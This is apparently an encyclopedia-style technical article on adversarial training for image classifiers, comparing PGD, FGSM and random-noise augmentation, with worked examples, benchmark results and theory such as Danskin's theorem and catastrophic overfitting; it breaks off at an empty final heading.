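# Multi-Step Adversarial Training Compared with Single-Step and Average-Case Augmentation

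## Worst-case, one-step and random perturbations

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to altered copies of its training examples, with each alteration chosen to raise the model's error. The goal is for the model to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed very slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the changes are usually too faint for a person to notice.

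Researchers choose the perturbation in three main ways. Multi-step training moves the input several times in directions that raise the error, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). Single-step training moves it once, usually by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Average-case augmentation draws the perturbation at random, without using the model. These methods differ greatly in the computation they need and the protection they give, and much of the difference already appears in a linear model small enough to work out by hand.

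*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". It used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and found such a change for every image tried. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise some sixteen times larger made the digits hard to read but still left 51% of them correctly classified. The paper also mixed adversarial examples into training, but the search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single gradient computation, the FGSM. Training on its output cut one network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow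 and Bengio, 2016) repeated the FGSM step several times at a smaller size, and showed that many of the resulting images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

### Classifier, loss and norm ball

A classifier takes an input x and returns one score per class; its prediction is the class with the highest score. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, x is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The scores depend on the model's weights θ. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

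Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and updates the weights to reduce the loss. The same backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. An ascent step keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

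Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The perturbation δ must therefore keep the image inside a ball of radius ε around the original, with distance measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value of any entry, so the ℓ∞ ball is a box in which every pixel value may go up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness levels. Common radii are 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for handwritten digits.

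Perturbation radii can only be interpreted together with their norms. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at every pixel value has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the radius of 0.5 that researchers usually allow under ℓ2. Neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the ℓ2 ball matches human perception very well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the ℓ∞ ball as a working notion of "looks the same" and left better notions to later research.

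### Three training objectives

Each method seeks weights θ that minimize an average loss over the training examples. The methods differ in which loss they use, and therefore in how they generate the perturbation δ.

| Training method | Loss for one example (x, y) | Choice of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case augmentation | E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] | random draws from a fixed distribution, such as uniform noise in the ball |
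| Worst-case training | max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | the most damaging point in the ball, which multi-step methods approximate |
| Single-step training | L(θ, x + δ, y) | the δ that maximises the linear approximation L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε |

The worst-case row is the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues made central to the field. The inner problem maximises the loss over perturbations, and the outer problem minimises that maximum over weights. This formulation is attractive because a small enough maximum loss at an example guarantees that no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction there. However, the loss of a deep network is not a concave function of the input, so gradient methods may stop short of the maximum, and the δ they return gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

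The average loss over random draws inside the ball can never exceed the maximum loss over the ball. Reducing the true worst-case loss therefore also limits the expected loss under every noise distribution that stays inside the ball, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out for uniform noise. A low average doesn't guarantee a low worst case, because the loss can still be very high at a few points. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) use an intermediate objective that requires robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, use "average-case" for naturalistic image damage. Here it means random draws made without the model's gradient, and blur, weather and compression are called common corruptions.

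The FGSM formula follows from the last row of the table in two lines. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). Near x, the loss at x + δ is roughly L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … , with one term per pixel value. Because the ℓ∞ ball is a box, each δᵢ can be set separately, and the best setting is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. That gives

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

and a predicted rise in loss of ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The size of each entry drops out of the perturbation; only its sign counts. In an ℓ2 ball the same reasoning gives δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, a step straight along the gradient.

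None of these methods needs outside data. In the ImageNet procedure of Kurakin and colleagues, each training step takes a batch of 32 images, perturbs 16 of them using the current network, keeps their labels, and updates the weights on the mixed batch. Because the weights have changed, the next step computes new perturbations. Extra or synthetic images can be added to any of these methods, but they make the methods harder to compare. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) banned them from its comparison of more than twenty fast training methods for that reason.

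### A linear example

One example is a two-class model with a single score s = w·x + b, where a positive score means the correct class. It has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.02, and the perturbation radius is 8/255, about 0.0314. An image with a score of 1 has a margin of 1, so its score must fall by more than 1 for the prediction to flip.

The worst perturbation lowers every input by ε. Each change moves the score by only 0.0314 × 0.02, or about 0.0006, but all 3,072 changes move it in the same direction, so the total shift is ε‖w‖₁ = 0.0314 × 61.44, or about 1.93. The score drops from 1 to −0.93 and the model is wrong. A radius of a little over 4/255 would have been enough to cause this error.

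If each input instead moves by the same ε in a random direction, up or down with equal chance, the changes mostly cancel. The score's expected shift is zero, and its standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂ = 0.0314 × 0.02 × √3072, about 0.035. A margin of 1 is about 29 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of draws would produce an error. Random signs would routinely shift the score by 1 only if the radius were about 230/255, nearly the whole range from black to white.

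The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is cross-entropy for two classes, is 0.31 on this image. The worst-case perturbation raises it to 1.26, while random signs raise it by about 0.0001 on average. Average-case augmentation would therefore train this model on almost exactly the same objective as no augmentation. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in general terms, and their networks trained on noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

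The two shifts in the example differ by a factor of √3072, about 55, which is the largest possible gap and occurs because the weights are equal. In general the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which falls to 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero weight and is about 44 for 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution. A similar square-root law holds well beyond this simple example. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) measured perturbations by Euclidean length and proved that, in d dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest effective one to cross a linear decision boundary. Their result extends to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. They also considered an attacker who can search only a random subspace of the inputs. If that subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a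 perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a large image.

### Where one step stops being enough

For the linear score, FGSM finds the exact worst case. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to x is a negative multiple of w, and moving x changes the size of that multiple but not the sign of any component. One step of size ε therefore reaches the corner of the box where the loss is highest, and a second step can't increase it. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

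Exactness also gives worst-case training of this model a closed-form loss. With labels y of +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), so training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every example's margin, y(w·x + b). This resembles an L1 penalty on the weights, but the term is inside the loss, so it matters less for examples with large margins.

One step therefore suffices if no entry of the input gradient changes sign anywhere in the box. Extra ascent steps can help only where the loss surface bends enough to break that condition. Whether deep networks bend that much within 8/255 is an empirical question, and early work mostly suggested that they do not. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and took the success of FGSM as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise directly by tracing a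 network's linear pieces along straight lines in input space. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, and there were significantly more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This undercuts the assumption of local linearity, but FGSM can still work as an attack because the loss on a bent surface can rise far enough along the first gradient to flip the label.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked a normally trained Inception v3 network on ImageNet. FGSM, which takes a single step, roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest radii, then did little further damage until the radius reached 32/255. The iterative version did more damage at every radius below 48/255. Both attacks were held to the same radius, so the extra damage came from recomputing the gradient at each step as the slope of the loss changed.

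Single-step training greatly widens the gap between accuracy under one-step and iterated attacks, so a one-step attack is a poor test of a model trained on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* trained networks against a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network rates least likely. At a radius of 8/255, this training raised accuracy against that attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. Accuracy against the iterated form of the same attack was only 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. Networks trained on FGSM examples even scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, an effect the paper calls label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the network can learn to use.

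### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each example within a stated norm and radius. The two can differ widely. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% at a radius of 8/255.

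The second figure depends on the attack. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and weak attacks flatter the model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to take the tuning out of the evaluator's hands. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

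- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 iterations. This is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes. The loss divides the gap between the correct score and the target score by a measure of the scores' overall spread.
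- FAB, also aimed at nine classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

An example counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The mixture guards against gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist. This happens with cross-entropy when a model is very confident. When the probability of the correct class is almost 1, the gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, so the attack can't use it to choose a direction. Croce and Hein showed that rescaling the scores can restore the gradient without changing any prediction. Such rescaling doesn't affect the ratio in the second attack. One defence in their survey kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Another resisted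 FAB completely but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack. Across 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases.

AutoAttack remains the standard attack behind RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that it does not show how close it came to the true worst case, and that leaderboards apply it at a single radius. The single radius matters because one model's accuracy may fall more steeply than another's as ε grows. When they varied the radius under the ℓ2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

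## Projected gradient descent training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small ascent steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. PGD-k means PGD with k steps. The method is called descent because going up the loss is the same as going down its negative. Mądry and colleagues made PGD the basis of adversarial training in 2017. Yi, Lai and Li (2026) still describe it as the most widely used method for the inner maximisation in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*.

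### The algorithm

The user chooses a radius ε, a number of ascent steps k and a step size α, which is the distance one ascent step moves each pixel value. Training then takes one batch of labelled images at a time and does the following for each image x with label y:

1. Draw a random perturbation from the ball and add it to x. This gives the starting point x⁰.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point xᵗ.
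3. Raise each pixel value by α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball. Under the ℓ∞ norm this is simple clipping: any pixel value more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest allowed value. Values below 0 or above 1 go back to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has taken k steps.
6. Compute the loss at the final point xᵏ with the original label y, and update the weights to reduce the average of this loss over the batch.

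Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where Π is the projection. The ball stays centred on the original image throughout. If it moved along with the current point, seven steps of 2/255 could shift a pixel value by 14/255 when the limit is 8/255.

The update uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason as in FGSM. Under the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the perturbation if its length exceeds ε. With one step of size ε and no random start, the algorithm reduces to FGSM. Each batch requires k + 1 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used a single random start per image during training because training goes through the data many times and draws a new start each time.

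### A curved loss in one coordinate

A second ascent step is useless on a linear score, but not on a curved loss. Take a single pixel value, measure its change δ in units of 1/255, and let the loss be 30 − (δ − 3)² with a radius of 8. The loss peaks at 30 when δ = 3, well inside the ball. (The formula goes negative towards the left edge, which cross-entropy never does, but only the shape matters here.)

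The clean image has δ = 0 and a loss of 21. The slope there is +6, so FGSM moves the pixel up by the full radius to δ = 8. The loss at that point is 30 − 25 = 5, which makes the perturbed image an easier example than the clean one.

PGD with steps of 2, also starting from 0, first moves to δ = 2, where the loss is 29. The slope is still positive there, so the second step moves to 4, where the loss is also 29 but the slope is negative. The third step returns to 2, and the point then alternates between 2 and 4 because the steps are too long to land on the peak. The loss at both points is only 1 below the maximum of 30. Steps of 1 would reach the peak exactly. From a random start at −6.4, seven steps of 2 end at 3.6, with a loss of 29.64.

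The projection does nothing in this example. If the loss rose all the way to the edge, the point would move to 2, 4, 6 and then 8, and the projection would keep it there. FGSM would reach the same place in one step.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues first tried PGD training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. After ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at a radius of 0.3. They then trained it with PGD, using 40 ascent steps of 0.01 at the same radius. Accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM, and 93.2% under PGD-40. A longer search, with 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, reduced accuracy to 89.3%, the lowest they measured for the PGD-trained network.

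This network was small enough to inspect. Only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters did anything, and each had a single nonzero weight. The layer made three copies of the image and set every pixel value below some threshold to zero. If a pixel is darker than the threshold by more than ε, no allowed perturbation can change the layer's output for that pixel. Thresholding suits digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and it has no obvious counterpart for photographs. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

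The CIFAR-10 experiments used a residual network and a version of it with layers ten times as wide. Each was trained separately on only clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. PGD training took 7 steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of all six networks in per cent, with every attack at a radius of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
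|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | clean images | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | PGD-7 | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD-7 | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The best network kept 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD-20. Mądry and colleagues called this significant but "still far from satisfactory".

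They also concluded that robust networks need much more capacity than networks that only need to be accurate on clean images, because a boundary that separates whole boxes around the training points has to be more complicated than one that separates only the points. The clearest evidence was their smallest MNIST network, with 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers, which learned the digits from clean images but predicted the same class for everything when trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under PGD-20 by only 2.1.

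Capacity may also help explain an earlier failure. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on iterated examples, but it did not become robust and its clean accuracy fell significantly. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. But their procedure also differed in using no random start and keeping half of each batch clean, and it is unclear from the two papers which difference mattered.

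### Label leaking and the failure of FGSM training

The wide network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images, more than the 90.3% it scored on clean images, but 0% of PGD images. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking, in which the network learns to recognise the restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces. At smaller radii, where the loss is often close to linear, they found FGSM a reasonable adversary to train against.

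A perturbation can reveal the label, as in this example with two classes. The loss falls as the score for the correct class rises, so the FGSM pattern for one label is the exact negative of the pattern for the other. A network that can detect which pattern was added to an image can predict the label without using the image's content.

Kurakin and colleagues defined an example's label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. Their FGSM-trained ImageNet network scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images at a radius of 8/255. A network trained and tested with a one-step attack towards the least likely class, which does not use the true label, scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial ones. Label leaking also disappeared under iterated attacks, probably because their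 output is more varied and harder to predict. They recommended that evaluators run FGSM with the model's predicted label instead of the true one.

They also found the effect in the MNIST classifier from the original FGSM paper, but it involved only 79 of 10,000 test digits and was masked by the errors the attack caused.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputed this explanation, reporting higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones even when the attack did not use the true label. It argued that one-step training naturally produces this effect by reshaping the loss until moving along the one-step direction lowers it. In the one-coordinate example, the loss likewise falls from 21 on the clean image to 5 after the full step.

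*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) supports the idea that the loss surface itself changes. It examined the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label to compute perturbations. A random step followed by one gradient step fooled this network more often than two gradient steps did. The network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples, a clear case of gradient masking.

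The CIFAR-10 experiments show a similar sign. The wide FGSM-trained network had 95.1% accuracy on FGSM images made with its own gradients, but only 53.7% on FGSM images made with a separate wide network trained only on clean images. Normally an attacker does best with the target's own gradients. Leaked labels could account for some of the 95.1%, but the network's complete failure under PGD shows that adversarial examples still existed. Later studies found that this collapse can happen suddenly, partway through single-step training.

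### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD training should protect a network against attacks nobody had tried yet, not just the ones they had run. Their argument has three premises: a low loss at the true maximum rules out every allowed attack on that example, PGD comes close to the true maximum, and a weight update that uses the gradient at that point reduces the worst-case loss.

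The first premise is sound, and for cross-entropy the threshold is explicit. If the maximum loss in the ball is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so the prediction can't change. But this guarantee covers only the examples that a network fits this well. On CIFAR-10, PGD-20 found an error for 54.2% of test images, so the guarantee doesn't apply to most of the test set.

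However, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that a perturbation can maximise cross-entropy loss and still leave the prediction correct. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each, so the prediction is still correct, with a loss of 2.21. The second gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first and misses the second, which is the adversarial example.

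Their remedy gives the attacker and the defender different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. For each wrong class, the attacker maximises that class's score minus the score of the correct class, then keeps the perturbation that gives the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the perturbation is an adversarial example; otherwise, none exists. The attack matched AutoAttack on robust CIFAR-10 models. Training with it avoided robust overfitting, the slow fall in robust test accuracy that often appears late in PGD training. But the final robustness was only comparable to that of standard methods, so the mismatch in objectives probably does little harm to PGD training on this dataset.

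### How close PGD comes to the maximum

The main evidence for the second premise is a restart experiment. Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on every image from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range without outliers. This held for both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the PGD-trained ones.

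The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations leading to them were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss surface evidently has many separate peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher peak, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

Even when 100,000 runs of one algorithm reach similar losses, they can all fall short of the maximum. Croce and Hein tested this on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with 1,000 test images. They ran PGD with momentum, a variant that carries over part of the previous step, for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes. Every run levelled off at a lower loss than they reached with Auto-PGD, their version with an automatic step size, so PGD with a fixed step had not been finding the maximum.

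The full AutoAttack suite left 44.04% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 model and 88.50% on the MNIST model, only slightly below the 45.8% and 89.3% left by the strongest attacks in the original paper. On MNIST the most damaging single attack was Square Attack, which uses no gradients and left 88.56%, while each of the two Auto-PGD attacks left 90.57%. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which concerned only gradient-based attacks, but it shows that a model trained to resist PGD can be slightly more vulnerable to other attacks. The thresholding in the MNIST network's first layer may be part of the reason, because it makes the gradient zero for many pixels.

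### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

The third premise concerns the last line of the algorithm. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the ball. It depends on the weights in two ways: directly, and because the worst δ moves when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, gives conditions under which the second effect drops out. If the loss is differentiable in the weights, its gradient is continuous in the weights and the perturbation together, and there is a single worst perturbation δ*, then

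∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y).

Training can therefore treat the perturbed image as a fixed input and need not differentiate through the k ascent steps that produced it.

The one-coordinate example shows both why this works and how it can fail. Let a weight w set the position of the peak, so that the loss is 30 − (δ − w)², with w currently 3. The worst-case loss is 30 whenever the peak is inside the ball, so its slope with respect to w is zero. At the true maximum, δ = 3, the derivative 2(δ − w) is also zero, as the theorem requires. At the FGSM point, δ = 8, the derivative is 10. An update based on it lowers w, which moves the peak left and reduces the loss at δ = 8, but the worst-case loss stays at 30. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns more generally that substantially suboptimal inner solutions can mislead the weight update.

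Real networks violate the theorem's conditions in more than one way. The least harmful violation is that the loss is non-differentiable at some points, because of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values. Mądry and colleagues argued that these points have measure zero, so training will practically never land on one.

Approximate maximisers are a bigger concern, since PGD finds local maxima at best. Mądry and colleagues suggested treating the local maximum as the global maximum of a smaller region around it and applying the theorem there. The update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, which is a much weaker guarantee than the original. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, and justifies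 the method instead by its good performance in practice against the type of perturbation used in training.

*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) replaces the exact maximum with a measurable criterion. At the current point x̂ it computes

c(x̂) = max ⟨x′ − x̂, ∇ₓL(θ, x̂, y)⟩ over all x′ in the ball,

which is the largest further gain that a linear approximation still predicts. The value is zero at a peak inside the ball, and also at a corner where every slope points outwards. In the one-coordinate example it is 0 at δ = 3, 12 at δ = 2, 24 at δ = 4, and 160 at the FGSM point. The paper proves that training converges if this value stays below a fixed bound, given some further assumptions. Convergence is not automatic without such conditions. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*,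 proved that it can fail even for a linear classifier when attacker and defender take turns playing their best response, although a robust equilibrium exists. Actual training takes small weight steps, so their result doesn't transfer directly.

The most serious problem arises when several perturbations produce the same worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any one of them gives a valid descent direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Mądry and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and inferred that it falls when they move the opposite way. That inference holds for smooth functions, but the worst-case loss is a maximum, which has a kink wherever two of its components tie.

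Training on the perturbation PGD finds can raise the worst-case loss if another perturbation ties with it for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss gradients with respect to them are (3, 1) at the first perturbation and (−2, 1) at the second. If PGD finds the first, the weights move by −η(3, 1), where η is the learning rate. The first loss falls by 10η, but the second rises by 5η, so the worst-case loss goes up however small η is. A step of −η(0, 1) would have lowered both losses by η, but finding that direction requires knowing about both perturbations.

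Exact ties are presumably rare in a trained network, but near-ties probably are not, because the restart experiment found many distant peaks with almost equal losses. Near-ties cause the same trouble once the weight step is large enough. Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, which collects several adversarial examples for each input and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, uses them to approximate the steepest direction over the full set of worst cases. On CIFAR-10, their method was more stable than PGD and improved robustness faster early in training. But PGD still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's values, and Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory could not explain why.

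The proof therefore fails, but the method still mostly works in practice. Mądry and colleagues cited the steady fall in adversarial loss during training as evidence that their updates worked. This is weak evidence on its own, because they measured the loss on examples chosen by PGD, the same attack they trained against, and an FGSM-trained network can also do very well on examples chosen by FGSM. The 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack is better evidence because it comes from attacks not used in training.

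### TRADES

PGD can maximise other losses besides the one on the true label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts: the share of examples the model gets wrong without any attack, and the share it gets right but which lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term and minimises

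L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)) over x′ in the ball,

where f(x) is the model's output for x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the prediction on the perturbed image departs from the prediction on the clean one, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The ascent steps therefore look for the point where the model disagrees most with itself, and the true label doesn't enter the search. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. At the clean image the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so PGD would never move from there. TRADES adds a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to get it started.

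On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES with 10 ascent steps of 0.007 at a radius of 0.031. With 1/λ = 6, the network reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD-20. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.30% and 47.04% in the same test, which used smaller ascent steps than their own paper. With 1/λ = 1, TRADES scored slightly higher than that model on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%. AutoAttack later reduced the 1/λ = 6 network's accuracy to 53.08%, still about nine points above the earlier model's 44.04%. The new loss may not account for all of the improvement, because TRADES also trained with three more ascent steps per image. The second term of the loss needs no labels, so unlabelled images can also contribute to it.

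## Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. A network trained on FGSM examples typically becomes moderately robust over the first 20 or so epochs (passes through the training data). Then, within about one epoch, its accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero while its accuracy under FGSM jumps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) counts a run as collapsed if PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%.

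Ordinary overfitting is a growing gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. Robust overfitting is the same gap in robust accuracy, and it opens slowly. In catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy collapses on the training images too, because the network has overfitted to the one-step attack. Robust overfitting can occur without this collapse. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a long schedule with a one-step method that resists collapse, and its PGD accuracy still fell from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% by the end of training.

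### FGSM with a random start

The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues scored 0% under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got FGSM training to work by starting the step from a random point η in the ball:

δ = Π(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))).

Wong and colleagues' method, FGSM from a random starting point, is PGD training with a single large step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had already put a random step before FGSM, but with a more restricted starting point and a step half as large. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, using ten random seeds for each. The older version averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD attack, with a standard deviation of 36 points, while the newer one averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation below 1 point.

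The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts at a radius of 8/255. Every run used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rose and then fell over a short schedule.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, no random start, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 | 7.9 |
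| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues described random-start FGSM as just as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD-7 on the same fast schedule scored 4.6 points higher. The saving in time is clearer, since reaching 45% robust accuracy took about 6 minutes with random-start FGSM and 17 minutes with PGD-7.

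On ImageNet, random-start FGSM reached 43.4% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255 after 12 hours on four GPUs. "Free" adversarial training, the main alternative, repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It took 52 hours to reach 43.3% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was higher (64.4% compared with 60.9%).

Because FGSM training had previously produced networks that only appeared robust, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with mixed-integer programming, which computes robust accuracy exactly. At a radius of 0.1, verified accuracy was 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The computation was too slow for larger radii or datasets.

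Runs without a random start and runs with a step of 16/255 both ended at 0% robust accuracy in the table. Wong and colleagues found that the failed runs had been fairly robust until a sudden drop, which they named catastrophic overfitting. Their simplest remedy was early stopping, which runs PGD-5 on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stops training when accuracy falls sharply. This saves some robustness, but training ends before the network has learned to classify clean images well, which is why clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

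### Why the random start helps

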